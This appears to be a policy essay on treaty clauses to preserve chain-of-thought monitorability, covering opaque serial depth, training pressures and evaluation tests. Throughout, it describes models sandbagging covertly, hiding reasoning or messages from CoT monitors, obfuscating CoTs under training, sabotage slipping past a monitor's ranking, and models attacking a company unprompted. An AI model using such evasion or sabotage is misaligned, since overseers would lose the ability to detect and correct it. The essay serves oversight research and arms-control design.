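OpenAI concludes from the maths test that Astra cannot yet hide long reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no CoT. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model could use its CoT for the harmless parts of a harmful task and leave out the rest, just as a conspirator who knows the police will read his notebook can still use it for train times and prices. The objection is sound, so the length of reasoning a task requires is only a rough guide to whether a monitor will catch misconduct.

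The sandbagging result matters most for a treaty. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or is hiding it, so monitoring its actions helps little. If a treaty limited dangerous capabilities, inspectors would have to rely on test scores. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests also showed the model respecting security limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of this evidence came from reading Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

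### Other developers, and the case for a clause

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but said the model's CoT was still legible and informative and showed no spontaneous attempt to obscure its reasoning. These are the companies' own assessments, and because their methods differ, they do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

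In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used tests of frontier models by AISI, which is outside the companies, to track the properties that monitoring depends on. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Even so, CoTs have been useful in a real investigation. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Outside investigators, including Greenblatt, relied heavily on the models' CoTs to work out what had happened. OpenAI has said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

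A clause would therefore protect the monitorability of AI reasoning, which is valuable but already declining. The drafter's next question is why, because a developer can undo some causes more easily than others.

### Loss through a change of design

A developer can choose an architecture that does more computation between written tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) used two stand-ins for monitorability, how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought. The paper found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

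That finding is consistent with the system card, whose assurance about architecture concerned only Astra's control over its CoT. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and then at OpenAI, went further, saying he and his colleagues believed the whole drop in monitorability came from greater intelligence, not from design or direct training pressure on the CoT. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing the design.

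Design changes are the easiest cause for a clause to address, because the developer chooses the design before training and an inspector with the specifications could verify it. But a ban that named only looping would miss an ordinary model with twice as many layers, which Raschka's comparison suggests is much the same thing. A limit on opaque serial depth, the amount of computation between readable steps, would cover both.

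### Loss through training pressure

Suppose a developer has a monitor read the CoT during training and penalises the model whenever the monitor finds signs of cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating still earns a higher score on the task, training favours the second option. The monitor then reports fewer problems while the cheating continues, and the developer has lost the means of noticing it.

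For this reason OpenAI tries not to grade the CoT. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says the company hid the CoT of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from such pressure in the long run. The company also wanted to prevent rivals from copying the model by training on its reasoning.

OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded CoTs in some training runs, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that Anthropic made a similar mistake, and suggests that this may be why earlier Claude models had more control over their CoTs than OpenAI's models did.

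Training can make a model's CoT harder to monitor even if the developer never grades the CoT. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen when training rewards only safe-looking outputs. First, the model may learn to make its CoT look safe too. Second, a safe-looking CoT makes a safe-looking answer more likely, because the model bases its answer on the text before it, so training reinforces both. The researchers devised two remedies that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

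Pachocki describes a related difficulty with agents, whose reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, instructions to other AIs and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

A clause could forbid developers from rewarding a model's chain of thought for looking innocent, and inspectors could look for breaches in the records of what training rewarded. But if two leading companies have done this by accident, the clause's drafters should expect more cases. The clause could require a developer to report the error and show its effect, without treating a first error as cheating.

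### Loss through growing general ability

A better model may need fewer written reasoning steps. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and its perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI's November study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a CoT. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT reasoning for their own models.

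AISI estimated that, without a CoT, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of the maths problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes, almost nine times as long. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general ability cannot explain all of this, since Astra's other abilities would suggest a figure of five to nine minutes. It adds that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in the March study but increased it in Astra. It lists two possible causes: the reported looping, and pretraining data that may now include many discussions of how companies monitor CoTs.

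OpenAI's later work partly supports the suspicion that several causes are involved. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can both increase controllability. OpenAI still concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, although it called its two measures imperfect.

If OpenAI is right that ability is the main cause, the outlook for a clause is worse than if the cause were a mistake by OpenAI, which could be corrected. START I offers a parallel, though no known source makes the comparison. Each side could choose what its missiles measured, so a builder who needed fewer measurements could lawfully send fewer. Similarly, a model that needs fewer words could reveal less without its developer breaking a ban on concealment.

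A clause that forbade this kind of loss would also limit how capable models may become, which would require a far more ambitious treaty. A clause could instead require developers to measure the loss and compensate for it. For example, they could run a smaller model that reasons for longer and accept the resulting monitorability tax, or refuse to offer a mode without reasoning, as OpenAI does with Astra. If monitorability still fell below an agreed floor, the developer would have to hold the model back until it had another way to oversee it.

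### Restoring monitorability by further training

Lost monitorability may be partly recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

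Here C is the CoT and Y is the output. H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the CoT, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model agrees to harmful requests half the time, a reader without the CoT has one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If the CoT always lets the reader predict with 90 per cent confidence whether the model will agree, about 0.47 bits remain, so the CoT supplied about 0.53 bits.

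The method needs no monitor and no human labels, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The researchers tested it on three models with deliberately degraded CoTs: one degraded by compressing the CoT, one by training against a monitor, and one by further training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged CoTs.

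Nobody has shown that the method would reverse a loss like Astra's, which OpenAI attributes mainly to greater ability. Mutual information also does not measure readability. A CoT written in a private code could be highly informative about the output but unreadable to people, so a developer would have to check separately that the text stayed in plain language.

The method also affects how a drafter should word the rule on training. A ban on any reward that depends on the CoT would be simple to state, but it would outlaw this repair along with the training that causes the damage. A narrower ban on rewarding a CoT for looking innocent would allow the repair, but inspectors would have to examine what each reward measures.

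## Defining legible reasoning by a model's design: opaque serial depth

Every transformer does some computation between one written token and the next, so a clause against latent reasoning must specify how much is allowed. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research propose measuring this computation by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a step humans can read. Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate an upper limit on this depth before training starts.

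### Circuits and their depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a measure from computational complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require, instead of counting a model's layers. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what counts as one. The small rescaling operations inside a transformer might or might not qualify, and an attention layer does more consecutive work than a plain linear one.

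In this theory, a circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. A gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number, such as replacing negative values with zero. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

Gates that run in parallel don't add to the depth. To add eight numbers, a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which takes three steps instead of seven. Adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

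Depth therefore measures how many steps must happen one after another, however much hardware is available. In one pass, a transformer can do a vast number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Complexity theorists widely believe that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve some problems, including certain kinds of planning. If so, a model with little depth would struggle to plan much without writing anything down.

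The formula for the depth of a network is

Depth(f) = min over C ( max over P in C ( Length(P) ) )

where f is the function the network computes, C is any circuit that computes f, and P is any path through C. In words, find the longest path in each circuit, then choose the circuit whose longest path is shortest. The circuit's size may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without that restriction, a circuit could store the right output for every possible input in an astronomically large table, and its depth would reveal nothing about how the network reasons.

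To get from depth to opaque serial depth, someone has to mark certain points in the circuit as readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens it reads and writes. The marks cut the circuit into stretches, and the deepest stretch sets the figure:

Opaque serial depth = max over u ( Depth(f_u) )

Here u is a readable point, and f_u is the function that computes u from the readable points before it. Each token a model writes is a readable point, so it ends one stretch of opaque computation and begins another. A model that writes ten thousand tokens therefore has no more opaque serial depth than the single pass that produces the last token.

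### Two worked examples

Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the counting on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and turns negative results into zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and turns negative results into zero (1 step), which makes 4.
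- The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same counting works on Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. The smallest has about a billion parameters and 26 layers, each of which combines attention with further processing of every token. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 steps. The other four look back over the whole text. Each of them adds 151 + 2 log₂ T steps, where T is the length of the text in tokens, because attention has to sum over all T tokens twice. Turning the input token into numbers takes 19 steps, and producing the output takes 29. The total is

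22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 19 + 29 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the depth is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only eight steps.

| Model | Layers | Depth formula | Depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
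| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured one circuit that they knew computed the same function as the network. They also published a program that calculates these bounds in seconds, a task that can take several hours by hand. The program misses some shortcuts, so its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand.

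The researchers also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model, which has 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower opaque serial depth, although their example also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 versus 48).

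### How depth grows in different designs

The table gives growth rates without constants. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width (how many numbers represent each token), and R the number of latent reasoning steps.

| Design | Depth grows like | Effect of reasoning for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | Very small, because each written token is a readable stop |
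| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | Nearly proportional to the length of a long text |
| Transformer with latent CoT | L × R × (log T + log D) | Each latent step adds a whole pass |
| Model with a lasting, unreadable memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Depth grows each time the model reads, processes and rewrites the memory |

A recurrent network passes internal numbers from each token to the next, so unreadable computation can build up across the text as well as through the layers. A model with a latent chain of thought feeds its final internal numbers back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. If the smallest Gemma model reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its opaque serial depth would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

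*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026), published in September, proposes a model that carries its internal state across every token of the prompt and the response. The number of processing blocks per token is fixed, but the hidden path lengthens in proportion to the number of tokens. With 20 blocks per token, it would pass through 200,000 blocks after 10,000 tokens. A rule that limited only the layers per token would allow this design, and so would a rule that required only that the model write text. A ceiling on depth over the whole path would rule it out for all but short texts. Zhang notes that any gains in reasoning have yet to be shown.

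### Which steps count as readable

The result of these calculations depends on which points someone marks as readable. The latent-reasoning version of Gemma has a depth of 4.5 million if a drafter treats latent steps as unreadable. The drafter might instead accept them as readable, perhaps because researchers can use the logit lens to translate internal numbers into the nearest words, and the depth of the same model would then fall back to about 4,490.

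Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no precise technical definition. They suggest two ways to decide whether a step qualifies. One is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from the marked step alone. The other is to ask what training rewarded that step for. A step that the model learned by imitating human writing probably uses words as people do, but this becomes less likely as reinforcement learning adds other incentives. In March 2026, they judged that pretraining still had more influence than reinforcement learning, but that much more reinforcement learning could change that.

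Experts already disagree about the same system. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that Google's DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, while Redwood Research classes it as a deep model. If a treaty let each party choose which points in a model's computation count as readable, a developer could reduce its reported depth by relabelling opaque points as readable. The parties would have to write the criteria for readability into the treaty.

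### Natural-language-rooted nodes

The most detailed criteria so far come from Redwood Research. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, judge a step by its origins in training. They call a point in the circuit a natural-language-rooted node if it meets these conditions:

- **Natural-language initialisation.** Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Text, code, images and audio all qualify.
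- **No expansion of the output space.** Virtually every token the model can produce there got its meaning from pretraining or has a fixed meaning that people understand, such as "end of text". This excludes feeding back internal numbers, adding an invented vocabulary, or passing on a blend of several possible words.
- **No change in the type of data.** The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else, such as another model's internal numbers.

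Without the last condition, a developer could get around the definition by building a latent-reasoning model, translating its internal numbers into English-looking passages after each step, and translating them back before the next. An inspector would see sentences, but their wording might have little to do with the model's reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues also disqualify any node that backpropagation runs through, a safeguard they think the other conditions already imply. Developers train networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from a result to find how small changes inside the network would improve it. In an ordinary model, picking a word interrupts this process. If a developer let it continue back through the words, training could turn them into whatever signals best suited the next pass, regardless of what they mean in English.

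The criteria are otherwise permissive. A node keeps its status even if developers use reinforcement learning, penalize length or train directly on the CoT, including when this makes the text illegible. It also keeps its status under distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a shallow model could learn a skill from a deep one that it would not have acquired alone, such as hiding messages in its text. They ask companies to disclose whether they distil from deep models, and a treaty could require that disclosure.

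### NLS depth

NLS depth is opaque serial depth with natural-language-rooted nodes as the readable points. For example, a computation has an NLS depth of at most 5,000 if some permitted circuit represents it and every path in the circuit that avoids those nodes has a length of 5,000 or less.

A permitted circuit has at most 10²⁶ gates, and each gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. The circuit can differ from the real model in details such as rounding, but it cannot be a shallower model that only matches its test scores.

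For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The smallest Gemma has 26 layers, and its logarithms round to 11 and 15, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their detailed count comes to 1,954, made up of 73 steps for each of the 22 short-range layers, 79 for each of the other four, and 32 for the output.

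That is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Most of the readable points are identical, so the difference comes from the gates and the shortcuts. The newer method lets one gate do several operations at once and packs two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit value. A treaty that set a ceiling of 4,000 without fixing the counting rules would allow this model under the newer method and ban it under the older one.

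Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) offers a solution to this problem. Companies would report a model's depth as a multiple of that of an open-weight reference model, calculating both by the same method and with the same shortcuts. A developer could then report "1.8 times the reference model" without publishing its architecture.

The drafter would also have to define the system whose depth counts. Sheffield and colleagues include everything the AI does on a task, even when many agents work on it together. If the agents exchange only ordinary text, the group is no deeper than a single pass of one model, but if they share unreadable memories, the whole chain of memories counts. Sheffield and colleagues exclude the model's training and the people and computers it interacts with.

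### Depth across open-weight models

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model with a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any secret model had more than twice that. Depth closely tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, because developers have made models reason for longer in text instead of adding many more layers.

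They expect opaque serial depth to keep growing slowly if developers stay with standard transformers. In open-weight models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under a well-known scaling rule, parameters should grow with the square root of training compute, so depth should grow with the eighth root of compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. This projection combines three separate trends, any of which could change.

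Two recent Chinese models have much more depth per layer than the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a small iterative balancing calculation twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes 100 steps, for a total of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 steps. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't do dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

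They are more concerned about the other model, Kimi-K3, which replaces some ordinary attention with a mechanism that passes information along the text more like a recurrent network does. They find its greater depth somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from extra layers. A treaty body would need a procedure for exceptions like DeepSeek's, and a developer could probably justify an exception by disclosing only how much computation and how many learned parameters the disputed operation uses.

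### Judging a model before training

A depth limit lets the parties settle an argument before anyone has spent much money. The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* weighs that advantage against a rule based on results. It first proposes such a rule: companies should use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers push it to try. This rule comes closer to what matters, and a company could meet it with any monitoring method that worked.

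One participant objected that people would start arguing over such a rule only after a team had put enormous effort into a model and had strong reasons to release it. Repeating the training run would be very expensive, and people would dispute whether the testers had tried hard enough. Someone replied that evidence of harm makes a design easier to stop. The participant answered that this evidence might arrive too late if a new architecture matched the old one at first and made hidden reasoning improve faster only in later generations. The company might already be committed to the design by then.

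The case for deciding early is stronger for a treaty than inside one company, because a government that waited would have to ask a foreign rival to discard a finished model over a contested test. The history of missile treaties also supports using a rule that people can apply by counting. The one breach the Soviet Union admitted under SALT I concerned a number of launchers and a deadline. The participant who defended architecture rules wanted to combine them with commitments on monitorability. That seems right, because a limit on design settles part of the argument before training, while tests of the finished model can reveal losses of monitorability that have nothing to do with its design.

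### Proving compliance and proving a breach

Every calculated depth is an upper bound on the model's true depth, so it can prove compliance but not a breach. If a developer produces a valid circuit with a depth of 15,000, the true depth is 15,000 or less, and the model complies with a ceiling of 20,000. If an accuser produces a circuit with a depth of 25,000, the developer can reply that there is a shallower one nobody has found yet, which would usually be impossible to disprove.

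A clause reading "no party shall exceed the ceiling" would therefore put the accuser in much the same position as Washington over encrypted telemetry. The clause should instead require the developer to produce a qualifying circuit before training the model. A developer that couldn't do so would be in breach, whatever the model's true depth. This would place the burden on the party that has the design, and the existing calculators would make that burden light for any ordinary transformer.

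The rule would need protection against contrived circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model may count as shallow in theory even when the practical way of running it involves long hidden reasoning. They suggest that decision-makers might consider only circuits that experts judge "natural" or "reasonable". Relying on their judgment would bring back some of the discretion the number was supposed to remove, but only for unusual designs.

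Sheffield and colleagues discuss a more formal definition, which treats any point where the model outputs only a small number of bits as readable, whatever those bits mean. Inspectors would no longer have to examine how the developer had trained the model. But a model that reasoned in an invented vocabulary of single symbols would meet the definition, so the parties would gain certainty but lose some of the legibility they wanted to protect.

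### What a depth limit leaves out

NLS depth stays the same when reinforcement learning turns a CoT into gibberish. It also stays the same when a developer trains a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps, because the pass itself is no longer than before. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a measure that required clean English would give developers a reason to train the CoT to look clean and could not be calculated in advance.

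Depth also does not measure honesty. It limits how much consecutive reasoning a model can do between words, but the model can still write words that misrepresent that reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory hide information in their text so well that no reader could detect it. They expect that training a model specifically to do this would probably work, and the model would be no deeper than before.

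OpenAI's November study identified reinforcement learning and model-written training data as causes of growth in CoT controllability. Neither has to change the architecture, so measuring depth would not detect growth from either one. A ceiling on depth also allows models that think better than their predecessors in a single pass.

Sheffield and colleagues say that once models are deeply recurrent, NLS depth barely changes when agents switch from exchanging text to exchanging internal numbers, though a swarm of agents linked that way would be much more worrying. They propose also measuring the largest amount of computation that any group of models performs without readable text between its parts. Redwood Research adds that agents could share some of the internal numbers they store for earlier tokens, which might let them communicate unseen while adding little depth. A clause could ban unreadable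 communication between agents outright and use the depth ceiling to limit reasoning inside each agent.

### Depth and the counting of launchers

Arms control negotiators have long limited what they could count, such as missile launchers, as a substitute for limiting the threat itself. The 1972 freeze on launchers held, but the Soviet Union fitted the much larger SS-19 into its silos, and the missile force the freeze was meant to restrain grew more powerful. The literature on opaque serial depth doesn't draw the parallel, but this history helps predict how a ceiling on that depth would work.

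A depth ceiling has the same weakness because it limits how many consecutive steps a model can take, not what the model achieves in them. draganover finds that models that predict text better can do more without a CoT. According to Pachocki, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so a ceiling at twice GPT-4's depth would have permitted Astra despite its large loss of monitorability.

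The proxy improves on those of the 1970s by avoiding the uncertain baseline that undermined SALT II's five per cent rule. If the parties use an open-weight model as their reference, both sides can calculate its depth exactly as the treaty prescribes. But the proxy is harder to verify. Satellites could count silos without Soviet help, whereas a model's depth is invisible from outside, so inspectors would need some way to check the reported figure.

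Developers can change the depth of some looped transformers after training by changing the number of loops. A model that runs with two loops today might run with twenty next year. Sheffield and colleagues regard the greatest depth used in practice as the most important figure, but they also see value in knowing the greatest depth at which the model would work well. START I took account of how many warheads a new missile had released in tests. An AI treaty could similarly count each model at the deepest setting its developer had ever used, in training, testing or service.

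### Where to set the ceiling, and how it would age

The table applies the projected growth of 1.22 times a year to three possible ceilings on NLS depth, set at two, four and ten times the depth of the deepest open-weight models. The third column covers the case where some secret model already has a depth of 34,000, the most that Sheffield and colleagues think likely.

| Ceiling | Ordinary growth from 17,000 reaches it in | Ordinary growth from 34,000 reaches it in | Hidden passes allowed to a model with a depth of 17,000 per pass |
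|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 | About 3½ years | Already there | 2 |
| 68,000 | About 7 years | About 3½ years | 4 |
| 170,000 | About 11½ years | About 8 years | 10 |

All three ceilings would exclude long latent reasoning. Even the smallest Gemma model, with a depth of 1,954 per pass, would reach nearly two million if it took 1,000 latent steps. The choice of ceiling matters much more for looped models, which can run two passes or ten. A ceiling of 34,000 would keep them close to present designs but might exclude a secret model that has no loops. The parties would need to exchange the depths of their existing models before setting the ceiling.

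The argument for any of these ceilings rests on where current models stand, because nobody has yet established the depth at which hidden planning becomes dangerous. This uncertainty favours starting with a low limit, since raising it later only requires both sides to agree to something their developers already want.

As models grew, they would reach the ceiling, and companies would ask to raise it. But better training would let a model do more at any given depth, so the ceiling would have to fall to preserve the same protection. The parties could ask a joint commission to review the ceiling every year, using tests of what the latest models can do without a CoT. START I's commission extended a deadline, but changing the ceiling would affect each side's most valuable products, and either side could block it.

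A reporting threshold below the ceiling would make the treaty less dependent on that one number. Redwood Research wants outside experts to assess monitorability roughly every six months, and suggests an extra review whenever a new architecture or training method produces a much deeper model. The reviews would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. A treaty might require such a review for a model at 1.5 times the reference depth and forbid models at three times that depth. The parties would then learn how monitorability changes with depth while they could still adjust the limit.

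## Defining legible reasoning by tests of readability, faithfulness and usefulness to monitors

A ceiling on opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning a model can do between words, but a model under the ceiling can still write text from which an overseer learns little. The alternative is to let the developer choose the design and require the finished model to pass tests.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Davies and Bearman describe what such tests would have to cover. They treat monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, where if one fails, the later ones no longer matter. They wrote the scheme for companies' public disclosures, so using it in a treaty goes beyond their proposal.

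| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The CoT exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Raw CoTs and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | An average readability score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful to the model's actual computation | Results from several faithfulness tests |
| A monitor can use it to catch harm | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
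| It adds to what actions alone reveal | The gain in detection from reading the CoT |

### Whether the model needs its CoT

Outsiders can see that a CoT exists by reading it, and the architecture gives them an upper limit on the reasoning a model could do without one. To find out how much a model really can do without one, testers make it answer at once, using problems for which they know roughly how long people take. They then fit a curve to the results:

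P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

P(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person time t, and the parameter a sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The no-CoT time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is 50%.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much the estimated horizon depends on the testers' choices. A direct fit to 31 sets of short-answer problems gave OpenAI's Astra a horizon of two and a half hours. But Astra got almost everything right on ten of the sets, which left little useful data for fitting the curve. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer problems and assumed Astra would fail them all, which cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. Dropping the sets on which Astra's results barely varied gave about nine minutes. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the half hour or so that AISI,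 the British testing body, measured on maths alone.

Astra would have passed under a 15-minute treaty limit only if the parties dropped the easy sets. The result also depends on how reliably Astra must solve the problems. On the 19-minute curve, the problems it could solve four times out of five take a person only a minute and a half.

### Readability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives a scale like the one Davies and Bearman recommend. A CoT scores 0 if it is gibberish, 2 if only parts of it make sense, and 4 if the reader can follow all of it easily. A second AI model grades the CoTs, but only those from hard problems that the first model solved, because on easy problems the CoT may be an explanation made up afterwards, and on failed ones it may merely reflect confusion.

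To check the grader, the researchers damaged good CoTs by encoding them, rewriting them in a fictional language or swapping words for nonsense. Scores fell from nearly 100 per cent of the maximum to between 0 and 50 per cent. The five models they tested in 2025 all scored above 97 per cent, so the test barely distinguished them.

A treaty would have to change the scale's rule that a CoT scores 0 if it is in a different language from the question. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, sometimes switched to Chinese. Between states that speak different languages, any natural language that inspectors can translate should count as readable.

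Treaty tests should also include long tasks. AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than before. According to OpenAI, AISI tested the model only on single questions and had early evidence that its reasoning may be less readable in the later stages of long tasks.

Readability is also a weak test, because a CoT can score 4 while revealing nothing about the answer. Emmons and colleagues separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Davies and Bearman rated the two measures equally and chose readability because it was more direct. A treaty would do better to require both, since a few fluent sentences would satisfy a requirement for readability alone.

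### Faithfulness

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a readable CoT can mislead, and recommend a different kind of test for each. First, a model may settle on an answer and then invent reasons for it. Cue tests check for this by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the CoT mentions the hint when it changes the answer. Second, writing the CoT may give the model room to compute even though the meaning of the words doesn't affect the answer. Perturbation and necessity tests cut or alter the CoT to see whether performance drops, as it should if the model relies on the reasoning written there. Third, the model may hide information in its exact choice of words, in which case its performance should drop when testers paraphrase the CoT without changing its meaning.

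Cue tests are harder to score than they sound. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…*, a critique of OpenAI's test suite, gives the example of a model that picks answer B 30 per cent of the time without a hint and 60 per cent of the time with one. In 100 runs with the hint, about 60 end in B, and about 30 of those would probably have ended in B without it. The hint explains at least half of the 60, but nobody can tell which half. OpenAI's scoring gives a monitor full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in any half or more of the 60.

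Testers have to discard questions on which the hint makes little difference. When the critics ran the test on three small open models, they could keep only 16 to 24 per cent of the questions in two of the sets, and 3 to 5 per cent in another. The questions they kept differed for each model, so two models given the same set were in effect given different tests.

The rule for discarding questions can produce a false trend. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, re-examined an apparent drop in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs. They used 60 per cent of the samples to decide which questions to keep and the other 40 per cent to score them. Too few questions remained to report a result, and the drop turned out to be noise. Under a treaty, a rival might have used the apparent drop as the basis for an accusation.

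Demanding complete faithfulness would also be a mistake. Guan and colleagues point out that a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its CoT is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the step can still follow it. Emmons and colleagues add that measuring faithfulness directly requires being able to read a model's internal computation. Faithfulness tests are therefore better used to prompt an investigation than to establish a breach.

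### Catching harm

To measure how much harm a monitor misses, testers need runs in which they know what the model did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes such tests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). An agent gets an ordinary software task and, in some runs, a secret side task. Testers remove the secret instruction from the record of the run, and the monitor rates how suspicious the record looks from 0 to 1. METR sets the threshold for flagging a run so that the monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent runs. A treaty would have to specify this false-alarm rate, because a developer can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

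The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a miss. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of its own systems, a monitor that had access to everything and a low threshold for flagging missed almost none of the sabotage. The monitoring system the company actually uses ranks alerts by urgency, and it sometimes ranked the sabotage too low to page the security team. A developer could honestly report either result. Davies and Bearman want companies to state how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use.

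It can be uncertain whether a model cheated in a given run. One of OpenAI's tests uses coding tasks that are meant to be impossible without cheating, for example because they require a program far shorter than the reference solution. The critics found a task with a limit of 96 characters and a reference solution of 1,317, which a model solved in 93 characters without cheating. Anyone who assumed that a pass meant cheating would have wrongly concluded that the monitor had missed it.

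### The gain from reading the CoT

Testers measure how much the CoT helps a monitor by comparing monitors that can read it with monitors that cannot, as OpenAI did with Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a case in which Astra was itself the monitor. With false alarms held to 1.5 per cent, it caught 54 per cent of sabotage from actions alone and 99 per cent when it could also read the CoT.

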